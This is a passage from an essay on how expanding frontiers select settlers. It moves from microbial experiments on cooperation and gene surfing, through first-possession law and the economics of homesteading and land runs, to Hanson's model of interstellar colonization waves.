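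Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation in an experimental Prisoner's Dilemma*, increased the disadvantage of cooperating by using a drug that slowed only the cooperators. In shaken liquid, the cooperators' share fell whatever its starting level, although cooperators alone grew faster than defectors alone. On a gel surface, their share fell at first but then rose as the colony spread. When the researchers replaced the table sugar with glucose, which needs no enzyme to break it down, the cooperators' share no longer rose.

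Only a few cells founded each new stretch of the colony's edge, so chance divided the edge into sectors with one type in each. Cooperators in a sector of their own fed mostly each other, so their sector advanced faster than neighboring sectors of defectors and widened into them. On a straight frontier moving at speed v_1, a patch that moves at v_2 widens on each side at a speed of √(v_2² − v_1²). A patch that is only 9.5 percent faster therefore widens on each side at about 45 percent of the frontier's speed, and will be almost 900 kilometers wide by the time the frontier has advanced 1,000 kilometers. *Competition at the front of expanding populations* (2026) likewise treats geometry, alongside fitness, as a strong influence on which lineages survive at an edge.

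In Van Dyken and colleagues' simulations, the cooperators' advantage disappeared when the population could expand only along a line, because groups then had no neighbors to outrun. It would also disappear if offspring traveled so far that sectors never formed.

Cooperators can sometimes win along a line too. In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) moved yeast along a series of small wells, and the cooperators outran a wave of defectors coming up behind. The defectors in this experiment depended on cooperators for food, whereas Van Dyken's could survive alone.

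Cooperators can expand faster than defectors pursue them and still fail to escape. In *The fate of cooperation during range expansions* (2012), Korolev solved a case in which defectors cannot survive below some critical density. If defectors invade cooperators' territory half as fast as cooperators spread into empty territory, cooperators break away when the critical density is above about 7 percent of carrying capacity. If defectors invade 90 percent as fast, it has to be above about 28 percent. Otherwise defectors travel in the same wave as cooperators, even though selection at the very edge works against them. Defense dominance would not stop defectors who arise among the cooperators themselves, though it would keep out those from elsewhere.

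Expansion had the opposite effect in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which spreads over gel with the help of a slippery substance that cells secrete for common use. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2024) put a population through repeated cycles of expansion. Cheaters invaded it, and eventually the colonies could no longer spread well. Cheaters did not invade in well-mixed liquid. Chance at the edge of an expansion can also separate different types that depend on each other, which Müller, Neugeboren and colleagues (2014) examined in *Genetic drift opposes mutualism during spatial population expansion* by growing yeast strains that feed each other.

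Cooperation in these experiments means making something that neighbors can use, and at a frontier the neighbors are mostly relatives. It does not involve restraint toward rivals. The yeast cooperators won because their sectors expanded faster, which fits the claim that frontiers favor speed. But they were faster because of a trait that puts the individual carrying it at a disadvantage, so those who sacrifice least for others do not always spread fastest. The advantage may also be temporary. Michael Desai, who worked on the experiment with Van Dyken, told Quanta Magazine that cooperators can die out once expansion stops.

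### When slower dispersal wins

Everything so far assumes that a few settlers can found a colony. Many organisms need others nearby, for instance to find mates, and their populations shrink when density falls below a critical level, the Allee threshold. *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (Korolev, 2015) showed mathematically that selection at the frontier can favor slower dispersal in such populations.

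In this model, faster dispersers have the advantage when the threshold is below a quarter of carrying capacity. Between a quarter and a half, the population can still expand, but mutants that disperse slightly less than the others become more common. Once they have taken over, even slower mutants can replace them. Above half, the population retreats. In Korolev's simulations, an invasion with a threshold of 20 percent sped up over time, while one with a threshold of 35 percent slowed and eventually stopped, with empty ground still ahead of it.

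Slow dispersers win here by benefiting from the risks that fast ones take. Fast dispersers often land where there are too few others for them to survive. Their arrival raises the density at the edge, which helps the slower ones behind them. Similarly, if coffee shops in a new town lost money until there were several of them, a chain's first branches there might go bankrupt while building demand for later ones. The result is theoretical and applies only where isolated colonies fail. An expander that can start a self-sufficient colony with a single ship would avoid this problem.

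### Chance and harmful mutations

In 2007 Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues put a drop containing two strains of microbe on a dish. The strains grew equally fast, so in a well-mixed population their shares would have stayed about the same. Instead the colony separated into large single-strain sectors as it spread, because the few cells at the edge left nearly all the descendants in the new territory. Biologists call this gene surfing.

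Harmful mutations can surf too. Van Dyken and colleagues explain that a fitter lineage has trouble catching up once it falls behind the front, because its speed through settled ground depends only on how much fitter it is, while the front's speed depends on overall growth. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues suspect that surfing mutations explain why their frontier beetles reproduced less. Obstacles can also stall a lineage regardless of its fitness, according to *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial ecology. In theory, harmful mutations can build up at the edge until local populations collapse.

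Surfing can also spread traits unrelated to speed. Van Dyken and colleagues calculated that it could in principle spread selfishness or even spite, just as it can spread cooperation. If only a few settlers start a frontier population, even their habits unrelated to speed may come to prevail over a vast territory simply because they arrived first.

### Settlers that plan and copy themselves

The toads' acceleration depends on sex, since fast parents have to find each other and combine their genes. Agents that copy themselves accurately would not speed up in this way or accumulate harmful mutations. Selection could act only on differences among the founders and any improvements the agents designed. But chance would matter less. Ochocki and Miller expect the fastest lineage to dominate the frontier in an invasion of asexual lineages. According to Williams (2019), that may be why evolution made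 the spread of thale cress less variable but the spread of both kinds of beetle more variable.

A planner can also change its behavior, which a toad can do only within narrow limits. Like the utilitarian in Carlsmith's example, it can hurry while there is empty ground and turn to other things after settling. It can also wait until it has enough supplies for a colony to survive, instead of losing settlers in colonies that start below the Allee threshold.

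The advantage of position carries over better, because whoever reaches an empty place first can use it to reach the next one, whether or not anyone planned the journey. But planners could send ships far beyond the frontier, so a rival lineage could jump past the leaders instead of staying trapped behind them.

Fisher's formula itself does not apply to ships, because it assumes settlers wander at random. A ship that flies straight to a chosen star and builds another ship there advances the frontier by one hop in the time the flight and construction take together. If each takes 100 years, cutting construction time by 20 percent makes the frontier about 11 percent faster. If construction takes only ten years, the same cut makes it less than 2 percent faster.

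## First possession and the cost of racing for it

Reaching an empty place first benefits a fast settler only if the first to arrive can keep it. First possession is the rule, or simply the fact, that an unowned thing goes to whoever takes it first. Where defense is strong enough, this may hold without any law, because nobody can remove the first arrival. Lawyers and economists have studied first possession mostly in relation to foxes, whales, farms and oil fields. Many of them see its appeal, but some economists also think it wasteful, because people who will own whatever they reach first have a reason to set out too early and spend too much getting there.

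### What makes the first taker an owner

John Locke gave the best-known justification for first possession in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people own their labor, and so come to own unclaimed things by mixing their labor with them, as when someone gathers acorns or plows a field. He added a condition, which philosophers call the proviso, that there be "enough, and as good, left in common for others." For example, a man who drinks from a river does not harm a neighbor who still has the rest of it.

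The legal scholar Carol Rose reviews the puzzles in this argument in *Property and Persuasion* (1994), which reprints an essay from 1985. One comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether he would own the sea if he poured a can of his own tomato juice into it.

Nozick also saw a problem with the proviso when supplies are limited. Suppose people take pieces of land until none is left for a latecomer. The last taker has broken the proviso by leaving the latecomer nothing. But then the previous taker left the last one no piece to take rightfully, and so on back to the first. A strict proviso therefore rules out even the first claim. Nozick preferred a weaker version, under which a claim is fair if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed open to all. A settler who honored either version would sometimes have to pass up land that a less careful rival would take, so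 the proviso can be a scruple in the sense of the fifth premise.

Judges have often decided ownership by asking only who took the thing first, though even that can be hard to settle. In *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case that CALI's *Acquisition by Possession* reprints, Lodowick Post and his hounds were about to catch a fox on empty land when Pierson, who knew of the chase, killed it and carried it off. The majority gave the fox to Pierson. It held that a hunter could own an animal by trapping or mortally wounding it, but that if seeing or chasing one were enough, the courts would face endless quarrels. Judge Livingston wrote in dissent that nobody would keep hounds and ride after foxes all day if a "saucy intruder" could take the prize at the end.

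Rose thinks the two sides were closer than they look. In her view, taking something means announcing clearly that it now has an owner, and the announcement is useful work because it tells everyone else whom to buy from and saves them from wasting effort. Whether an announcement is clear depends on its audience. Whalers off Cape Cod shot finback whales, which sank at once and floated up one to three days later, sometimes miles away. By local custom, a whale belonged to the crew whose marked lance had killed it, and the finder got a small fee. A federal judge upheld the custom in *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), reasoning that nobody would hunt the whales if any finder could keep them.

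Richard Epstein defended first possession in a 1979 article, *Possession as the Root of Title*. Bell writes in *Title in the Shadow of Possession* (2024) that Epstein defended the rule mainly because societies have long used it and because it puts things into private hands quickly. Bell adds that the law must sometimes recognize holdings that already exist in fact, or it will lose its relevance. Under strong defense dominance, the law would have to recognize every holding for this reason.

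The rule is also easy to apply, since a judge only has to find out who came first, and it gives each thing an owner who gains from looking after it. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli 2004) illustrates this incentive with a simple model of investment. A farmer with a one-in-four chance of losing the harvest to someone else will invest as if the crop were worth only three quarters of its price, and won't plant at all if anyone may take the crop.

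In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986), the economist David Haddock objected that any rule with a single test would identify a clear owner, and that for most of history the test has been strength. The Normans knew that the Saxons had been in England before them but conquered it anyway. Haddock called first possession "a civilized form of mightiest possession," because someone still has to enforce it.

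### Owners and intruders among animals

Many animals respect ownership without anyone to enforce it. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker, 1976) explains how this could happen. Suppose two equally strong animals dispute a territory. If both fight, the winner gains V and the loser is injured and loses D, so each can expect (V − D)/2. With V = 6 and D = 10, that is −2.

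Now suppose that every animal fights when it is the owner and retreats when it is the intruder. An intruder that attacks anyway meets an owner who fights back, so it can expect to lose 2, whereas it would lose nothing by retreating. An owner that gives way loses a territory worth 6 that it could have kept. Neither gains by breaking the convention, so it lasts as long as D is larger than V, even though owners are no stronger than intruders. Defense dominance has a similar effect, since it makes an attacker lose more by taking a place than the place is worth.

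In the simple model, however, the opposite convention is just as stable. If every owner fled and every intruder fought, no animal would gain by behaving differently. Game theory can therefore explain why animals settle disputes by a convention, but not why the convention favors whoever came first.

The speckled wood butterfly became the standard example. Males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and in 1978 the biologist Nick Davies reported that the resident always drove off the intruder. When he got two males to treat the same patch as their own, they fought much longer. Later researchers questioned the example because residents may win simply by being warmer or better fighters.

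A convention that protects early arrivals gives everyone a reason to arrive early. Hanna Kokko modeled the consequences in *Competition for Early Arrival in Migratory Birds* (1999). A bird that reaches the breeding grounds too soon risks cold and hunger, but a bird that waits for good weather may find the best territories occupied. Each bird therefore tries to arrive a little before its rivals, and the whole population can arrive earlier than is best for breeding. If all the birds came later in the same order, they would get the same territories at less risk. Birds in good condition can bear the cold more easily, so they tend to arrive first.

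### The race to claim early

Economists reached a similar conclusion independently. Yoram Barzel showed in 1968 that competition can make inventors innovate too early, and Haddock applied the argument to land. Lueck and Miceli give the general derivation.

Suppose a corner in a growing suburb would earn a coffee chain a yearly rent R, meaning its income after running costs. The rent grows at a rate g, the interest rate is r, and opening the shop costs C, after which the chain holds the corner forever. If it opens at date T, its gain at that date is

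R(T)/(r − g) − C.

The first term is the value of a rent that starts at R(T) and grows forever. (It is finite only if g is below r.) A chain with no rivals picks the date that makes this gain largest after discounting it back to the present. Each year of delay costs it that year's rent but saves a year's interest on C, so it should wait until

R = rC.

A chain with many identical rivals cannot wait that long. The corner is worth more than C well before then, so one rival can profit by opening a little earlier, and another by opening earlier still. The process stops only when opening brings no gain at all, which happens when

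R = (r − g)C.

With r at 5 percent, g at 3 percent and C at 100, the best time to open is when the rent reaches 5, but the race brings the opening forward to when the rent is only 2, about 30 years earlier. The winner pays 100 for a corner worth exactly 100 and so gains nothing. Waiting until the best date would have gained the chain 150, because the corner would then have been worth 250. Discounted to the date of the race, that lost gain is about 33. Economists call this rent dissipation, the loss of a resource's net value through what claimants spend racing to get it.

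The race brings the claim forward by ln(r/(r − g))/g years. C does not appear in this formula, so a lower cost of claiming moves both dates earlier by the same amount. Faster growth in the rent widens the gap between them. At 4 percent growth, the corner would open 40 years too early.

In Haddock's example, resources that earn 200 a year on an Eastern farm would earn the same on an unclaimed Western farm in year t, and another 10 more each year after that. They should stay in the East until year t. But at a discount rate of 10 percent, someone will occupy the Western farm ten years before then, and the losses over those ten years will exactly cancel the value of all the later gains.

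Claimants can also waste resources without moving early. Anderson and Hill (1981), in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, point out that people competing for ownership can afford to spend up to the entire gain from private ownership. That gain equals what society would lose if the resource stayed open to everyone. They call this "the tragedy of private rights creation." When Britain licensed North Sea oil and gas in the 1960s, it rejected a formal auction and favored companies that promised to explore more. In effect the companies bid by promising wells, many of which they might otherwise have drilled later or not at all.

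When the first taker gets the whole resource, the danger is that people will race to claim it. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, distinguishes this case from those where people can own only what they take from the resource. Nobody could control a wild bison herd, so hunters owned only the animals they killed. They had no reason to leave any for later, and their hunting depleted the herd.

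### What the winner keeps

The race uses up the whole gain only if the rivals are alike. Lueck and Miceli show that a claimant with lower costs can move just before the rival with the next-lowest costs and keep the difference. If one chain can open the corner for 80 while the others need 100, it still has to open when the rent is 2, but it gains 20 because the corner is worth 100. With no rivals, it would have waited another 23 years for a gain worth about 38 at the date of the race, so it keeps a little over half of what it could have had.

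If its cost advantage is large enough, the lowest-cost claimant loses nothing to the race. If it can open for 40, its best date is when the rent reaches 2, which is also when its rivals would first find the corner worthwhile. In general, it can ignore the race if its cost is no more than (1 − g/r) times the next-lowest cost, or 40 percent of that cost in this example.

Lueck and Miceli cite models in which everyone knows who has the lowest costs, so no one else competes and no value is lost. But if rivals can buy or copy the leader's methods, they will spend money on catching up, which also wastes value. Rivals find it harder to erode advantages that come from talent or luck.

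The winner of such a race needs only lower costs than the runner-up, so it doesn't have to be ruthless. A scruple that raised the leader's costs from 40 to 90 would reduce its profit but still leave it with the corner, while one that raised them from 80 to 110 would lose it the corner. Whether a scruple loses the leader the race therefore depends on how close the competition is.

Open races also favor patient claimants. A claimant content with a return of 4 percent would break even on the corner when the rent was only 1, about 23 years before rivals who require 5 percent. People who care a lot about the distant future could therefore win, whatever else they care about. Overly optimistic people could win too. A chain that wrongly expected rents to grow by 4 percent instead of 3 would also move when the rent was 1, and would pay 100 for a corner worth 50.

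A locust, which wants territory for its own sake, would behave much like the optimist. If it valued each corner at twice its market price, it would arrive before any profit-seeker but pay more than the corner could earn back. It would gain territory but fall behind in wealth, at least while its rivals could invest the same money elsewhere at 5 percent. Once nothing was left to claim, the territory might matter more.

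### Homesteads and land runs

The United States allocated land by first possession on a large scale in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim 160 acres for a $10 fee and would own the land after living on it and improving it for five years. According to *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024), homesteading moved 270 million acres from public to private hands. Much of this land was also for sale at $1.25 an acre, or $200 for 160 acres. Land worth less than that attracted only homesteaders, while more valuable land also attracted buyers.

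The Oklahoma land runs were literal races. At noon on April 22, 1889, roughly 50,000 people set off to claim land in a tract of about two million acres, enough for some 12,000 standard-size farms. Four years later, more than 100,000 people raced for about 40,000 claims in the Cherokee Outlet, farther north. Because the government set the starting time, settlers could not legally arrive years early, as in Barzel's model. They competed instead by getting fast horses and good places on the starting line. Some entered before the signal and became known as "sooners." The government used a lottery for the next big opening in Oklahoma, in 1901.

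Ordinary homesteading also wasted resources, though less visibly. Anderson and Hill write that, to meet the government's conditions, settlers planted trees that were not otherwise worth planting, built irrigation systems that could not pay for themselves and plowed land better suited to grazing. They also argue that the farms were usually too small. By contrast, settlers who arrived before the government opened an area often formed claims clubs, which registered claims and settled disputes. These clubs generally did not demand needless improvements, and some did not require members to live on their land. Anderson and Hill argue that the rules differed because club members, unlike members of Congress, had to pay for any waste their rules caused.

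Some of the damage may have lasted. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land*, a study of the Homestead Act's long-run effects, found that areas more exposed to homesteading have lower property values, incomes and levels of education today. Allen and Leonard (2021), in an earlier version of *Late Homesteading*, report that early homesteads were still less developed than comparable sold land 140 years later, because the farms hindered later commercial activity. They did not find this effect for later homesteads. Neither result directly measures the losses from the race, but both suggest that how land first gets an owner matters.

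Economists disagree about how much the races wasted. Lueck and Miceli list studies of homesteading and water rights that found the races wasteful, and others of homesteading, mining and patents that found little loss. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* argues that rushes for water in the American West need not have used up the water's value. Nobody knew in advance where best to divert a stream, so arriving early gave claimants no special advantage to race for, and later claimants learned from their searches.

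Douglas Allen argues in *Homesteading and Property Rights* (1991) and later work that the rush was the purpose of homesteading, because free land drew settlers quickly into contested areas, where their presence secured American control. When the Homestead Act passed, the United States faced rival claims to the West from the Confederacy, foreign powers and Native nations, and land that the government could not protect would have sold for little. Allen and Leonard make the case at book length in *Why the Rush?* (2026). On this view, part of the value lost to premature farming was what the government gave up to secure territory, and that loss may have been smaller than the cost of an army.

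Allen and Leonard have to explain why 63 percent of the homesteads in their sample came after 1895, when no army threatened American control of the West. They think the remaining threat was legal. The government had taken large areas from Native nations without valid treaties, and courts might later order it to return the land. But once settlers had built farms and towns there, a court would probably award money instead. The doubtful titles also kept land prices low and discouraged buyers, which left more land to homesteaders.

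To test this, Allen and Leonard classified land according to whether tribes had given it up more or less voluntarily or the government had taken it. Claims on taken land were 18.5 percentage points more likely to be late homesteads, compared with a baseline of 43.6 percent. In Montana, 84 percent of the land that officials set aside for larger homesteads under a 1909 law was taken land. If this interpretation is right, the government used settlement to make earlier seizures irreversible, and the difficulty of taking land back protected the government as well as it would have protected a first possessor.

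### Land that somebody already held

Much of the land settlers raced for had owners. The area they entered in the 1889 run had belonged to the Creek and Seminole nations, which ceded it in 1866 so that the government could settle other tribes there. By 1889 people usually called it the Unassigned Lands.

Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), use the geographer William Denevan's term, the Pristine Myth, for the idea of an empty continent. Estimates of the population north of urban Mexico when Europeans arrived range from 1.2 million to 18 million, and recent estimates tend toward the lower part of that range. Every part of the continent was claimed by at least one nation. A French traveler in 1669 reported six square miles of cornfields around each Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) village, and in what is now Arizona, one Pima canal system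 carried enough water for about 10,000 acres. Europeans had more trouble recognizing other land uses, such as burning forest to make room for game and gardens.

Rules about possession made it easy to overlook such uses. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court chose between people who had bought land from Native tribes and people who held titles from the United States. Rose notes that those with federal titles argued, among other things, that the tribes had never done enough on the land to own it. Chief Justice John Marshall avoided that argument and ruled for the federal titleholders on other grounds, writing that "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the Conqueror cannot deny." Locke had compared America's supposedly wild land unfavorably with the farms of settled owners. If only fences and plowed fields count as labor, hunters and people who move with the seasons own very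 little.

A similar question came up between settlers. In *Brumagim v. Bradshaw* (1870), a dispute over land in San Francisco, one side claimed ownership through a man who had repaired a fence across a peninsula and grazed cattle behind it. The other side answered that the fence had a gap and that cattle were the wrong use for land so close to a growing city. The court told the jury to decide whether the man had done enough to notify the public of his claim. Rose points out that outsiders may not recognize a use as ownership if it seems unsuitable to them. In a later essay, *The Law Is Nine-Tenths of Possession* (2014), Rose adds that courts generally treat possession as acting the way an owner would. Whoever sets the standard for how owners act can therefore also decide which land counts as empty.

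Taking land from its holder is aggression even if the taker doesn't recognize the holder. Much of the settlement of the American West was therefore aggression, even where settlers believed they were claiming vacant land. Some of it was openly violent. *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, a working paper covering more than 200 tribes in 21 western states, finds that small groups of settlers in places with almost no government drove most of the conflicts. Fewer people died where the tribe was well organized and militarily strong.

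Treaty terms also followed the balance of strength. According to Allen and Leonard, tribes on the Great Plains kept huge territories as long as the federal government lacked the power to take them. Both sides' land was hard to attack at first, but after about 1870 the government could take tribal land, while its own remained hard to attack. In 1877 it cut Sioux lands from 134 million acres to 15 million, and between 1887 and 1934 the policy of dividing up reservations took another 90 to 100 million acres from tribes across the country.

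Expansion helped bring about the change. Carlos and colleagues find that even sparse settlement next to Native land sped up its transfer to the United States. Each new settlement strengthened the United States' position in the next negotiation, so settling land it had already gained helped it take more. The first premise, that agents can keep what they hold using few resources, may therefore be true when expansion begins but become false as some expanders outgrow their neighbors.

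A rule that requires visible use also puts restrained owners at a disadvantage, because a newcomer may think that land left wild or saved for later has no owner. Lueck and Miceli note that water and mineral law often contains "use-it-or-lose-it" rules, under which owners who leave a resource idle can forfeit it. Where such rules apply to territory, holders can keep a place only by exploiting it, or at least appearing to.

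## Hanson's model of the colonization frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson asks what would happen if a race for unowned territory lasted thousands of generations, with the winners of each stage starting the next one in front. The Oklahoma land runs, by contrast, were over within a day, too soon to change what the settlers were like. The paper is still unpublished, but later writers on space colonization still build on it.

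In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is a craft that carries what it needs to start a colony. It lands at an oasis and turns the raw materials there into a growing colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Many of these break down or hit dust on the way. Each seed must commit to one oasis before landing, and if somebody already holds that oasis, the seed is too weak to go on to another.

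Hanson assumes that the first seed to land on an oasis keeps it, and he ignores any differences in the resources needed to defend oases. His model therefore leaves out conquest. Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) spelled out the military assumption that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need for a good chance of taking it. Hanson allows that long-distance weapons might destroy an oasis with little effort, but the attacker would not gain its resources.

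The number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is what Hanson calls generational growth:

G = R/(C A).

R is the stock of resources the colony has built up by the time it launches, minus what it used for the launching equipment. C is the amount of resources needed for one more seed, so the colony can launch R/C seeds. A is the number it must launch for one to survive on average. If a colony can launch a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, G is 1,000.

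Colonists can trade these quantities against each other. Waiting longer raises R, and flying farther raises A. Faster seeds and hardier seeds both require more resources, but hardier seeds fail less often.

### Why spare growth turns into speed

If x is the length of one hop and T is the time that growth and flight take together, the edge of the settled region advances at a speed of x/T. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) uses the same ratio for the speed of a front of probes, and adds that if probes are slow enough, the drifting of the stars themselves will spread settlers faster. In Hanson's model, colonists at a stable leading edge must follow the strategy that makes

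x/T as large as possible, subject to G ≥ 1.

For example, suppose that seeds fly at a tenth of the speed of light and that half of the remaining seeds fail in each light-year of flight. The number of seeds a colony could launch doubles ten times in its first 100 years, ten more times in the next 50, and ten more in the 100 years after that. The table shows how far a colony can send its seeds and still expect one to survive.

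| Colony launches after | Seeds launched | Length of hop | Flight time | Speed of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 thousand | 10 light-years | 100 years | 5.0% of light speed |
| 150 years | 1 million | 20 light-years | 200 years | 5.7% of light speed |
| 250 years | 1 billion | 30 light-years | 300 years | 5.5% of light speed |

A colony could also launch its million seeds after 150 years but aim them at oases only ten light-years away. About 1,000 would survive, so the lineage would multiply a thousandfold each generation. But it would advance only ten light-years every 250 years, or at 4 percent of light speed. A lineage that sent the same million seeds 20 light-years would only replace itself each generation, yet after 10,000 years it would be about 170 light-years ahead.

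The same thing happens at any edge where G is above 1. Some colonists there could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of everyone else. Unless they all died out, their descendants would form a new edge. This can continue until colonists have converted all their spare growth into speed and G equals 1. On average, only one seed from each launch then survives to start a colony, however many seeds the launch contains.

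Colonists spread fastest if they let each colony grow before launching again. In the example, the best time to launch is when the doubling time lengthens from five years to ten, which exceeds the average doubling time of 7.5 years since landing. Until then, an extra year of growth lengthens the next hop by enough to outweigh the delay. Hanson proves more generally that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the edge don't launch until their growth has begun to slow.

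Hanson applies this to the solar system. Human growth has sped up over the long run, from a doubling every quarter of a million years among early humans to one every thousand years after farming began and one every 15 years or so since the Industrial Revolution. Colonists who aimed only to stay in front would therefore not leave in earnest until that trend had reversed. Rivals in Barzel's race for a single prize gain by moving too early, but colonists at a frontier have to win one hop after another, and a colony that launches too early has too few seeds to go far.

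Making seeds hardier greatly improves their odds of surviving a long flight. In the example, one plain seed in a trillion would survive a flight of 40 light-years. If seeds were twice as hardy, so that half of them failed every two light-years instead of every one, one in a million would survive. If their hardiness doubled again, one in a thousand would. A colony planning such a flight would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources per seed to double its hardiness. The same holds for any other innovation that halves the risk along the whole route.

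After enough generations, nearly everyone at the edge descends from colonists who used close to the fastest possible strategy. Hanson describes their lives as "rapacious and hardscrapple." They strip an oasis without regard for its condition after the seeds leave, and spend little on luxuries. They accept high risks for each seed, since losses average out over a wide frontier. But they also plan ahead. Where oases become scarce, as at the rim of a galaxy, they would stay longer and fly more slowly to get more seeds across the gap.

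### Falling behind

Even the fastest strategy can't keep a lineage in front forever. Some seeds land late or in a poor spot, and these accidents add up. To work out what happens to the colonists who fall behind, Hanson assumes that they value a landing for the later landings it makes possible. They choose how long to stay, and how far and how fast to fly, so as to maximize

U = G Q U′.

Here U is the value of a landing, Q is the chance that a seed will find its chosen oasis free, and U′ is the value of a landing in the next generation. At the very edge Q is 1, and each launch leads to one new colony that is as well placed as its parent. Farther back, many oases already have owners. Each launch there leads to more than one new colony, which makes up for the less valuable position of each. On average, later generations fall further behind the edge and increase in number. Because colonies at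 the edge only replace themselves, all the growth that fills the region behind them comes from colonies farther back.

Stragglers also stay longer at each oasis before launching than the leading colonists do, accept poorer oases, and spend more on finding out which ones are free. If seeds can't be made any hardier, each generation sends out more of them at a lower speed. But colonists won't accept growth below a certain rate, and some oases never get a colony.

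The colonists who remain at an oasis after its main launch are in a similar position. If the launch has used up the best materials and slowed their growth, they want to leave as soon as they can. This is why Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Hanson (1999) explains in *Burning Cosmic Commons* that colonists use up whatever supports fast growth. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for instance, the wave might leave many asteroids and few comets. The resources left behind are those that don't help anyone get ahead of the frontier.

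Hanson wanted to explain why space looks empty. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found nothing that intercepted even 1 percent of any star's light, which is odd if expanding civilizations are common and use what they can reach. He proposed that a wave of colonists could have passed through long ago and left most of the matter and starlight untouched because exploiting them took too long. His account predicts, among other things, a distant wall of frontier activity, debris from failed seeds, and a shortage of the materials that support the fastest growth. Hanson left it to astronomers to look for these.

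Hal Finney objected on a mailing list in 2000 that selection has no influence on colonies that can no longer reach the frontier, so nobody can predict what they will do. In reply, Hanson compared them to the crew of a submarine trapped on the seabed. The crew will keep trying to escape even if they have no chance, because their ancestors survived by trying when the chance was small. The comparison works for colonists who have fixed instincts or who want to be in front for its own sake. Colonists who hurried only to get resources for something else would have no reason to keep hurrying once they had lost the race.

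### What the result depends on

The leading-edge result needs five conditions:

1. Colonists advance by many short hops, and each colony launches the next generation.
2. Their values differ at the start or change along the way, and offshoots mostly inherit them.
3. Colonies are independent enough to act on their own values.
4. The wave continues for long enough, without running into another wave.
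5. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it.

The condition about hops could fail if seeds could travel far enough. Hanson assumes that no seed can quickly and reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, which rules out the direct launches to distant galaxies that MacAskill considers. He wrote in a later exchange that his model requires only that faster seeds take more resources to send, so light speed doesn't have to be an absolute limit.

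Variation and inheritance conflict, because accurate copying preserves a lead but creates no new differences. Hanson writes of needing "enough" stability of personality, variation in personality, and generations. But he suggests a shortcut, in which even one or two founders who wanted to win the race whatever it took could calculate the best strategy for themselves, and their descendants would take over the frontier if the race went on long enough.

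How fast colonists can move between worlds also matters. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) describes simulations of a Milky Way in which each civilization gets a random colonization strategy. Some strategies are "parasitic," corresponding to r-selection, and others "mutualist," corresponding to K-selection. The parasites won only if interstellar colonization was fast enough. Otherwise the mutualists did better, as K-selected species do on remote islands. Because the speed that favored the parasites required so much energy, the paper concludes that mutualists probably dominate the galaxy. Hanson's wave likewise depends on a steady supply of fresh oases.

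People have argued most over the condition about claims. In 1998 Wei Dai, another participant in the mailing-list discussions, suggested that colonists could police each other and attack the descendants of anyone who broke the rules. Hanson answered that enforcing property rights would slow the law-abiding colonists down, and that the resources needed to catch "sooners" who slipped ahead would rise exponentially with their lead.

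The leading-edge condition shows why. If a lineage is already moving at the highest sustainable speed, pursuers can gain on it only by exceeding that speed, so fewer of them survive each hop. In the numerical example, each light-year of the sooners' lead multiplies the required pursuing force by about five. To catch sooners ten light-years ahead, the pursuers would have to start with about ten million times as many colonies as they want to have at the end.

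Several people on the list found it hard to believe that intelligent beings would let such a race happen. Hanson replied that to prevent it, colonists would need the ability to coordinate and to commit themselves, and that intelligence and compassion were irrelevant. He compared them to companies that agree to keep prices high. All of them benefit from the agreement, but each can gain by secretly undercutting it. His answer would change if some technology could project force farther and faster than reproducing colonists can travel, but he found that hard to imagine.

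Coordination could still prevent the race if it came early enough. Hanson describes a "crucial era" that begins when competitive interstellar colonization becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send later, richer and better-equipped forces to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. As growth and invention slow, it loses that ability. Once enough colonists with different personalities are far enough away, threats and rewards from home no longer affect them. But colonization would be slow if a strong central government kept all colonists to one standard personality for a million years and that personality wanted to colonize slowly.

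In a later essay, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects governments to be strongly tempted to ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit, because a single lineage that escaped and kept expanding could undo their success everywhere else.

Competition at the edge might encourage cooperation on a smaller scale. Colonists who follow the same path outward could form what Hanson calls a thread, in which they keep outsiders away and avoid sending seeds to the same oasis. Threads whose members cooperated well would outrun their neighbors and gradually take over more of the frontier, as cooperative yeast sectors did in Van Dyken's experiments.

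Hanson makes two further assumptions that favor the frontier. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and everyone has it, so the home system can't invent a faster seed and overtake the leaders. He also assumes that neighboring oases gain little by working together. He admits that people living far behind the frontiers of recent history have competed well with the pioneers, which he attributes to economies of scale. For example, a coffee chain with all its shops in one city can share a warehouse and a roastery, which may be worth more than being first in the next town. If neighboring star systems gained as much from sharing resources, a well-developed interior might be able to send out faster seeds than the edge could.

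Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years. A few such cases are enough for his argument. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Hanson wrote with colleagues, says that any one civilization may have only a tiny chance of producing sustained, rapid expansion, but the exceptions could have a hugely disproportionate effect on the universe.

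### Who holds the interior

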